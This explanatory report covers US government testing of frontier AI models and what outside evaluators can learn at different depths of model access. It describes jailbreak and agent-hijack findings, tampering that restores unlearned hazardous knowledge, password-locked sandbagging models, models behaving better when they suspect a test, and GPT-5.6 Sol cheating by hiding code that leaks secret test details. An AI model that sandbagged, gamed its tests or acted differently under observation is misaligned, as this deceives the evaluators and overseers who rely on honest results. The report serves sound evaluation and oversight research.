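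CAISI's own agreements with developers are broader and cover public safety as well as national security, so the government may learn more than it would from the order's process alone, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, mentioned it and called the process "productive". OpenAI rates Astra at its highest level of cyber risk, but nobody outside the process can say what the government testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

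Courts can do little to check the process, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Members of Congress can ask about it. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which five senators sent to the administration on 3 August, asked for the standards for restricting a model, the names of the agencies and officials who decide, and the procedure for a company to contest a decision. It also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and under what legal authority. The senators offered to accept a classified annex, so the administration could answer without making secrets public. The letter has no legal force, however, and the senators concluded that a rigorous process would need a law.

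### What happened to CAISI in 2026

The government's specialist testers had setbacks during the same months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall succeeded him. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described CAISI's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

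In June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's summary of the article, this was a pause while the government put the order into effect, and it came amid concern about the misuse of advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results inside government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

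The decision on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came within days. According to the five senators, the Commerce Department cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak. Commerce and Anthropic then negotiated in private for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Commerce lifted all restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after talks with the administration, and launched it on 9 July.

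According to Transformer, CAISI played only a peripheral part in both cases, although it had apparently tested Anthropic's model shortly before the shutdown. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. He held technical meetings with the company and the administration after the White House's first response to Mythos. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. This account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and other officials may remember the events differently.

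Elected or appointed officials, rather than testers, should probably decide whether to block a product, but they need to know how serious the problem is. A jailbreak that works on one kind of question calls for a different response from one that unlocks everything, and telling them apart takes the kind of testing CAISI does. The senators asked how the administration would separate isolated jailbreaks from capabilities that pose an unacceptable risk. If CAISI gave officials an answer in June, it doesn't seem to have resolved much.

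Fall resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the center while keeping his own job.

CAISI has not stopped publishing entirely. In July, it and UK AISI published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Representative Ro Khanna quoted the assessment in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (Khanna, 2026), but complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study these in its own AI Action Plan. In October the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), worked with the NSA and CISA to issue ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get around their operators'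 controls (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Both publications are useful, but neither gives the public any information about the American models that companies submit for testing.

### Closeness to the White House

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Their account, published in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, is consistent with a plan reported in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

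Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others reply that working closer to the president could give the government's testing center more prominence, and perhaps more money.

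This reply has some merit, because in June CAISI seems to have had technical findings that no one was required to consider. An institute with direct access to the president's staff might have had more say over Fable and Mythos. UK AISI benefits from a similar connection to the prime minister.

Still, prominence helps the public only if the center can report what it finds. The White House would now give the center more standing, but it also dismissed a director after four days, and one of its officials helped stop the reports. Nobody has described a safeguard that would prevent a repeat. The promised money is also uncertain, because Congress controls the center's appropriation.

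### Which faults come with government testing

UK AISI has no more legal power over companies than CAISI does, but it still publishes some findings, such as the Kimi K3 assessment, and others reach the public through developers' system cards. Transformer reports that the institute also contributes to the work of British regulators and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's cyber defence agency. Government testers can therefore make some findings public and influence other officials without a special law. However, the British record only shows what an institute can achieve when companies cooperate.

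The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, by comparison, crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, as the Associated Press notes. Unlike crash data, a full account of a model's hacking abilities might well help an attacker, which justifies withholding the exploits and the test questions. The government could still publish which model it tested, for how long, in which risk areas, and whether the developer fixed the problems before launch.

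Most of the faults in the American process therefore come from its design. Officials could publish the framework and the criteria for trusted partners now. They could also add biological risks, ask for earlier versions of models, and have outsiders with security clearances check the benchmark. The order already allows agencies to share assessments with researchers "as appropriate", so outsiders could review even some of the classified work without a new order.

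Other changes need Congress. The order cannot support mandatory testing, and one administration's promise not to interfere with the center's director or reports would not bind the next. The House bill that would write CAISI into law would make the center harder to abolish or sideline, and would commission a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, State or War, because Commerce's job of promoting business may conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has secure facilities and supercomputers. The Department of War could offer expertise in military uses of AI, but the center would probably publish even less often there.

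Some faults would remain in any government process. The testers' superiors also want economic growth, military advantage and re-election, and legal protection can only limit how much those aims affect the findings. Some of the evidence will stay secret for good reasons, but secrecy makes it more likely that a false negative, a result that misses a real danger, will go unnoticed. If the NSA's benchmark overlooks a way of attacking a power grid, publishing the score won't reveal the gap. Someone else has to run different tests on the same model, with enough access to find what the government missed.

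## What evaluators can detect at each depth of model access

An evaluator who can only exchange messages with a model has to infer everything from its answers. One who can also retrain the model, or read the numbers inside it, can look for things the answers don't reveal. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to make what is now the standard argument for deeper access. It distinguishes three levels of access, with names taken from software testing. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about what happens inside the model. White-box access gives the evaluator everything inside the model, including the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input) and the gradients, which show how the output would change if one of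 those numbers changed slightly.

Casper and colleagues concluded that deeper access allows much closer scrutiny, and that readers can't interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had. When they wrote, outside testers of closed models had, as far as the public knew, received only black-box access and some documentation. The point about interpreting audits is hard to dispute, because a report of no problems means little if the auditors only typed in questions for a week. Later experiments have tested whether deeper access allows closer scrutiny, and they support that claim better for some kinds of access than for others.

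*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods available at each depth. The list is groundwork for three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which also cover information and time. Researchers draw the borders between depths differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access or very close to it.

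### Black-box access

At its most basic, black-box access gives the evaluator the same product that customers will get. Charnock and colleagues also include earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought, and permission to switch off the safety classifiers, because the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs.

Classifiers are separate programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. A test measures the whole product when they are on and only the model when they are off. Testing the model alone matters because an attacker may later find a way past the classifiers. A blocked answer shows that the classifiers worked once, but not what the model would have written. Similarly, a helpful-only version removes the model's own refusals, and the raw chain of thought can help explain the failures that remain.

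Some people have argued that evaluators need little more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code for checking an AI system's performance, and gave input/output auditing as an example. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more cautiously that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show what the system would produce in use, and they require the developer to expose less. The same test also works on any kind of model, and an evaluator can repeat it as often as needed. These are good reasons to start with black-box tests, but such tests can miss behaviour that rarely appears in the outputs.

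Suppose a model does something dangerous on a fraction p of prompts, and an evaluator tries n prompts chosen independently at random. The probability that none of them triggers the behaviour is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000, the evaluator sees nothing 37% of the time after 10,000 samples and 5% of the time after 30,000. In general, a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once takes about 3/p samples. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that answers ten million such prompts a day would produce the behaviour about a thousand times a day.

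Collecting 30,000 samples is easy for short questions. But if each sample is a task that takes an AI agent an hour, an evaluator with five days would have to run 250 copies of the model around the clock and then check all the transcripts.

The formula also holds only if the test prompts resemble real use. If the behaviour depends on a trigger phrase that no test prompt contains, p is zero in the test and a larger n doesn't help. Good testers raise p by choosing prompts where they expect trouble, but they can only choose kinds of prompt they have thought of. They can't try every prompt, because there are more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the observable universe.

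Testers also have to guess how a model would sandbag, or hide an ability. A model that knows the right answers and avoids them should score below chance on a multiple-choice test, which ought to reveal the sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that were instructed to underperform, and it did not catch them. One, a version of Llama, had shifted its answers towards option E by 21 percentage points, which a count of answer positions would have exposed. Larger models may well underperform in some other way.

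Black-box access carries the lowest risk for the developer, but extras such as a helpful-only model or a list of successful jailbreaks add to that risk. A dishonest evaluator could use the model to plan a cyberattack, and the list would be useful to criminals.

### What testers found in the safeguards in 2025

Two pairs of collaborations in 2025 show how much testers can find without seeing a model's activations or gradients. In May, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. It could read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI turned off some protections so that testers could attack the others separately, and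 stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts.

UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many harmful requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described places where the product's configuration let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed problems and the institute attacked again, and the two met roughly every week. Towards the end, building a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

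CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have used this to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

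Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic provided models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. The testers also saw the classifiers' scores, which showed whether a change to a failed attack had brought it closer to success. An ordinary attacker would learn only that the attack had failed. One of the universal jailbreaks the testers found disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw.

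These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and NIST credits the work with concrete security improvements. The extra access let a small team find in weeks some of what a patient attacker might find over many months, so the tests can be informative about real attacks even though no criminal gets the monitor's reasoning or an account that OpenAI won't ban.

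Classifier scores count as grey-box access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, but nearly everything else the companies gave the institutes was black-box access with good documentation. Neither company mentions giving them activations, gradients or permission to fine-tune. A developer can therefore give evaluators a lot of useful access for testing safeguards against outside attackers without opening the model itself.

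### Grey-box access

Grey-box access adds some of the numbers the model computes while producing each answer and, in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. The simplest of these numbers are log-probabilities. To write each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, then usually picks one partly at random. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of those probabilities, and an evaluator can use them to measure the model's tendencies with less noise than by sampling answers.

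A model taking a test of 100 multiple-choice questions has some probability q of answering each one correctly, and q varies between questions. An evaluator who sees only the model's answer scores it 1 or 0, and the randomness of that answer adds a variance of q(1 − q). With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read off q itself, which leaves only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the values of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance per question falls from 1/4 to 1/12, and the standard error of the average score falls from 5 percentage points to 2.9. An evaluator who saw only one answer per question would need 300 questions to match that precision.

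Log-probabilities can reduce the number of queries needed by much more when the behaviour is rare. If the dangerous response is one short, known phrase, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a single query can reveal a 1 in 10,000 chance of it. However, most dangerous answers can take many forms. A model that reasons first may also reach a different answer each time, so the evaluator still has to sample the reasoning. Log-probabilities also don't help the evaluator choose which prompts to try.

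The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They then attacked 65 models, made up of checkpoints from each method and one existing model. Five kinds of attack changed only the prompt, while the other six tampered with the model itself by altering its activations, removing some weights or fine-tuning it.

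They measured the hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
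| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

An evaluator who could only prompt the representation rerouting model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering restored nearly all of it. Two of the five prompt attacks used the model's gradients to find good prompts, so an ordinary black-box tester would have had fewer attacks available. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but it damaged the model so much that the model's writing was often not fluent.

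Fine-tuning probably uncovered biology knowledge the models already had rather than teaching it to them again, because the attacks used so little training. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points against six of the eight methods.

Che and colleagues argue that tampering is worth testing even on a closed model, whose users can only write prompts, because it gives a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI staff then ran private attacks that their co-authors had not seen, and fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60. Tampering tests can therefore help an evaluator estimate the worst case, though they may also make a well-protected model look more dangerous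 than it is. All 65 models came from one small original, and frontier models may respond differently. *TamperBench* (2026) has since gathered many of these attacks and defences into a common toolkit, which should make it easier to check whether they do. For models that anyone can download, or that a thief might copy, tampering is itself one of the risks to test.

### A test of sandbagging detection

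In the unlearning experiments, the knowledge was hidden because researchers had tried to remove it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that kept an ability but concealed it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to find the ones that were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as switching languages, or another feature that might look suspicious.

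In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people. It could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but it could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly and suspected all three honest models of sandbagging. It also said it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. The red team had trained Cedar, a large model, to imitate the answers of a much smaller one, so its mistakes looked like honest mistakes.

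In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained the models on a single correct example of a test task, and Cedar's scores jumped. But the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time before it could train Oak, the other sandbagger, on the hacking tasks where Oak underperformed. Later analysis found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points.

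Fine-tuning was better at recovering hidden ability than at proving that a model had hidden it, because an honest model also gained 10 points on a science test after seeing one example. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities mostly wants to know what a model can do at its best, and can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low. However, training the models not to refuse recovered none of the hidden ability, which suggests that a helpful-only version is a poor defence against sandbagging.

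The experiment was small, with only two sandbagging models in the main game. The red team also trained the concealment in directly, and password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without being directly trained to. Even so, the most successful method needed only fine-tuning and a good example, not a view of the model's internals. If a developer will grant only one form of access beyond a helpful-only model and raw chain of thought, this experiment and Che and colleagues' results both favour fine-tuning.

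Developers have reasons to hesitate to grant deeper access. An evaluator's training data and notes could show others how to remove a model's protections. A skilled evaluator can also use log-probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design that the developer keeps secret.

### White-box access

With white-box access, an evaluator can read and change every activation, compute gradients and choose exactly what further training rewards. Gradients make the search for dangerous prompts more efficient because they show which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. Evaluators can also examine activations for signs that the model represents information missing from its output. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish two kinds of activations, such as those from honest and dishonest statements.

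Probes were the most successful method in the first phase of the sandbagging game. They gave high deception scores for Cedar on many tests, which transcripts and prompts had failed to do. But they also reacted to double negatives, a harmless habit the red team had deliberately trained into an honest model. The blue team noticed this but couldn't correct for it, and didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes the same weakness in the wider research, where probes work differently from model to model and struggle with unfamiliar kinds of deception.

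Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against expecting too much from internal access in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%, well above any white-box tool. Some white-box tools helped on the easier models, but one that pushed the model's activations towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

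The most successful tool used a second model to write many different text openings, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Most commercial chat services don't allow this, so even the "black-box" result depended on more access than a customer gets. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and some tools failed to help because it ignored or misread the good evidence they produced. A human specialist might learn more from the activations. Still, the experiment shows that white-box access is much less useful to an evaluator who lacks good methods for using it.

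White-box access carries the greatest risks for the developer, because activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer the model and, in the worst case, to reconstruct its weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run whatever analysis they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights.

### Evaluation awareness

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) presents evaluation awareness as the main reason to give evaluators internal access. A model that can deceive people and can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. It sometimes writes in its chain of thought that it suspects a test, but it may also suspect one without writing it down. In that case, an evaluator would need to examine the model's activations, and ideally change them so that the model mistakes the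 test for real use. Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the results of black-box tests.

Its best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on o3, a reasoning model. The researchers edited o3's chain of thought and measured how often it took covert actions. When they removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts in other cases, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is fairly direct evidence that o3 behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test. The experiment required less than white-box access, since the researchers only needed permission to edit the model's reasoning text.

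The evidence that a model can be aware it is being tested without saying so comes from Anthropic. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in the activations 6.5% of the time, but in the written reasoning only 0.8% of the time. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed most of it. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

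This supports Apollo's concern, but it doesn't show that awareness always changes the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) treats recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it as separate things, so finding one doesn't establish the others. Awareness can also make a model behave either better or worse than it otherwise would. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences.

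Written signs that a model is aware of being tested are often rare as well. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found them in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition for 11 of 15 models, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few in its own tests. This is only slightly reassuring because, as the second paper acknowledges, models may notice a test without mentioning it.

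The internal measurements are uncertain too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) could detect test conditions in the activations of every model it studied, with a best score above 0.7 for each. A probe that scores 0.7, when shown one test and one ordinary conversation, correctly identifies the test 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the activations contain information about test conditions, but the probe is not accurate enough to judge a single conversation. It may also be responding to the formal style of test questions rather than to the model's belief that it is being tested. Changing the activations gives better evidence, because the model's behaviour should then change as well, but the change might affect something else, such as how careful the model is in general.

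Researchers can check the method on a model whose behaviour they already know. Hua and colleagues, whose work is also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it acted in a test as it did with real users. Nobody can check the method this way on Mythos Preview, because nobody already knows how it behaves.

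All the closed-model results Apollo cites come from developers or joint projects with them, so they show more about what internal access can do for a company's own staff than for an independent evaluator. Apollo specializes in testing for deception, so it would also benefit from the access it asks for. But models' apparent ability to recognize tests is already affecting outside evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

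Apollo's most defensible request is that outside evaluators be able to change a model's activations if the company's own safety tests relied on doing so. The company could refuse only if it showed that the evaluators don't need this access or have an equally good alternative. The request holds up even if these methods are generally unreliable. Outsiders would then need the access even more, because the company has already used the results in its own safety assessment and someone else should check them.

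## What evaluators are told, and how long they get

An evaluator can have deep access to a model without knowing what the developer trained it on, how customers will use it or what the company's own tests found. Deep access is also of little use to an evaluator who has to report within days. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat information and time as separate parts of access, and combine them with depth in their three levels.

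### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues sort the non-public information a developer can share into four kinds and divide each into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources the developer left out | Estimate of how much hazardous material got past the filters | Controlled searches of the datasets |
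| Deployment settings | System prompt | Sampling settings | Design of the scaffolding around the model |
| Internal evaluation results | Yes-or-no statements about the company's own findings | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and test transcripts |
| Safety measures | List of the measures in place | Accuracy of the filters | Datasets used for safety training |

Knowing what a model was trained on mainly helps evaluators interpret a low score. If a model does badly on a virology test and the developer left virology papers out of the training data, the model probably lacks the knowledge. But if the developer estimates that its filters missed a tenth of those papers, the model may still have some of that knowledge, and the evaluator should try fine-tuning before trusting the score. An evaluator who can search the training data can also check a suspiciously high score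 by looking for the test questions there.

Evaluators who know a model's deployment settings can judge how closely a test resembles the product. For example, if the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) prohibits discussing pathogens, a refusal is weak evidence of what the model knows. Scaffolding, the program that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can also change results greatly. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, the horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's scaffolding, but METR's rough estimate was under an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffolding. The comparison is imprecise because METR couldn't run both on the same tasks, but an evaluator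 who had used only Codex would have reported a much less capable model.

Information about safety measures helps an evaluator judge how much a failed attack or a clean result means. For example, METR knew that its own monitor, which searches a model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, had caught 79% of a set of artificial examples, so it could easily miss a real one. A developer may be the only one with such a figure for its filters. Without it, an evaluator who sees ten prompts blocked can't tell whether the filter stops nearly everything or just happened to stop those ten.

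Evaluators who are given a company's internal evaluation results can compare them with their own. If the company got a much higher score on a similar test, the evaluator's elicitation was probably weak. Sample sizes and confidence intervals help show whether the gap could be due to chance, and transcripts can show whether a broken test caused it.

### What OpenAI's assurances told METR

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows that even minimal disclosure can help evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a wider "assurance checklist" and says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

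The attestation mostly guards against weak elicitation. If OpenAI's staff had got far better results from GPT-5 than METR did, the company could not honestly have made the statement. The attestation also puts the company on record, which makes a false answer riskier. However, it covers only what OpenAI knew, and a company that has never run a comparable test can truthfully say it has no contradictory results.

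Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an evaluator has badly underestimated a model, and that the company would know about half of such errors and admit to nine in ten of those it knew about. The company would give a clean attestation in 55% of the cases where the evaluator was wrong and in all the cases where the evaluator was right. After a clean attestation, the chance of a bad underestimate would fall from 10% to about 6%. If the company tested so thoroughly that it would know about nine errors in ten, the chance would fall to about 2%. An attestation is therefore most informative when the company's own testing is good, which the attestation alone doesn't establish.

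METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any technique known to "drastically improve performance" and knew of nothing that would "directly contradict" METR's core results. These answers could be true even if OpenAI had not shared a technique that improves performance moderately, or knew of evidence that casts some doubt on the results without contradicting them. METR said it had not independently verified the answers and had assumed they were true.

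A company can also give a wrong answer in good faith. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's sabotage reports, it asked for similar assurances, then followed up in writing and in interviews with employees. The follow-up helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about how its training methods might make the chain of thought harder to monitor. A yes-or-no form would probably not have revealed this.

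Evaluators give up some of their freedom to publish in exchange for confidential information. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said the company's review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that it could freely publish anything based only on public information. But a company has more control over whether the public reads a conclusion when that conclusion depends more on what the company disclosed in confidence.

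### The 20 business days in the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice is the main official text that gives a figure for testing time. Providers of general-purpose AI models can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. In the part reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code promise evaluation teams, including independent external ones, enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most of the serious risks and testing methods it covers.

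The Code requires time "as appropriate" to the risk, the method and the method's novelty, so Charnock and colleagues overstate it when they sometimes call the 20 days a requirement. An evaluator repeating a familiar test on a slightly improved model might need less time, and one trying a new method might need more. The period also covers design and debugging, some of which an evaluator can do on an older model, so a company could argue that preparation counts towards the 20 days. The figure applies to the full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The Code also provides for lighter checks during development, which don't have to follow these rules.

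AEF-1, a standard from evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum, says that evaluations of substantially new systems often need at least 20 business days. This is similar to the Code's figure and suggests that the Code's figure is realistic, although evaluators benefit from asking for more time.

### How long evaluators have actually had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, has the fullest public list of testing periods and covers launches up to April 2026. The author compiled the list with the help of an AI model and asks readers to check the original sources. The last column of the table below gives the number of weekdays, calculated from the reported dates or period.

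| Model and launch | Evaluator | Reported period | Source | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen | About 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues | 5 or fewer |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen | 6 |
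| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | METR | Not stated | METR | Unknown |

None of the known access periods reaches 20 business days. METR's access to GPT-5 came closest. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July, 20 weekdays before the launch on 7 August, but did its evaluation in about three weeks, and public sources don't show whether it kept access until the launch. Government institutes got no more time than private evaluators. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and CAISI had a one-week window.

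These cases may not be typical, because many companies and evaluators don't publish the length of access. Some outside testers seem to have had longer access. Experts began testing versions of GPT-4o in early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch, and Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But neither company said how long any individual tester had access. Charnock and colleagues believe that no frontier company has given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and the public record is too vague to confirm or refute this.

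Better reporting would settle such questions with little effort. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to report the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in their results and any conflicts of interest. Adding the length of access would help readers judge what an evaluator could have missed.

### What a short period rules out

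According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less can use existing prompts and public benchmarks to find obvious vulnerabilities. They usually can't design new methods, build scaffolding for a particular model or repeat tests that went wrong.

METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but less usable testing time. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and OpenAI told it on 11 November that the newer one was final. The next day, OpenAI said METR should ideally rerun its tests because a bug might have affected the results. That left about two days before METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. METR examined only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs of sandbagging, and said it hoped to check the reasoning in all its main tests in future.

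Sometimes an evaluator has no result to report. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and a second on 26 January. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to make a formal assessment. Declining is more honest than publishing a weak result, but it meant the model launched without one of its planned outside checks.

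METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that evaluators also need time to deal with cheating. Sol often cheated, for example by hiding code in its submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Evaluators could find and close such loopholes and run the tasks again, but the model might then find others. METR does not say whether lack of time kept it from doing this.

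METR relied partly on information from OpenAI because its own test of Sol was inconclusive. Other benchmark scores that the company had shared, together with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, led METR to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A developer's information can therefore partly make up for an inconclusive test, but it makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a large file of documents is of little use to an evaluator with no time to read it.

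### Delay and changing models

Companies have a serious objection to a longer period. The extra time could delay releases and take up staff who have to support the evaluators. Competitors launch record-setting models every five weeks or so, so a four-week delay could erase much of a company's lead.

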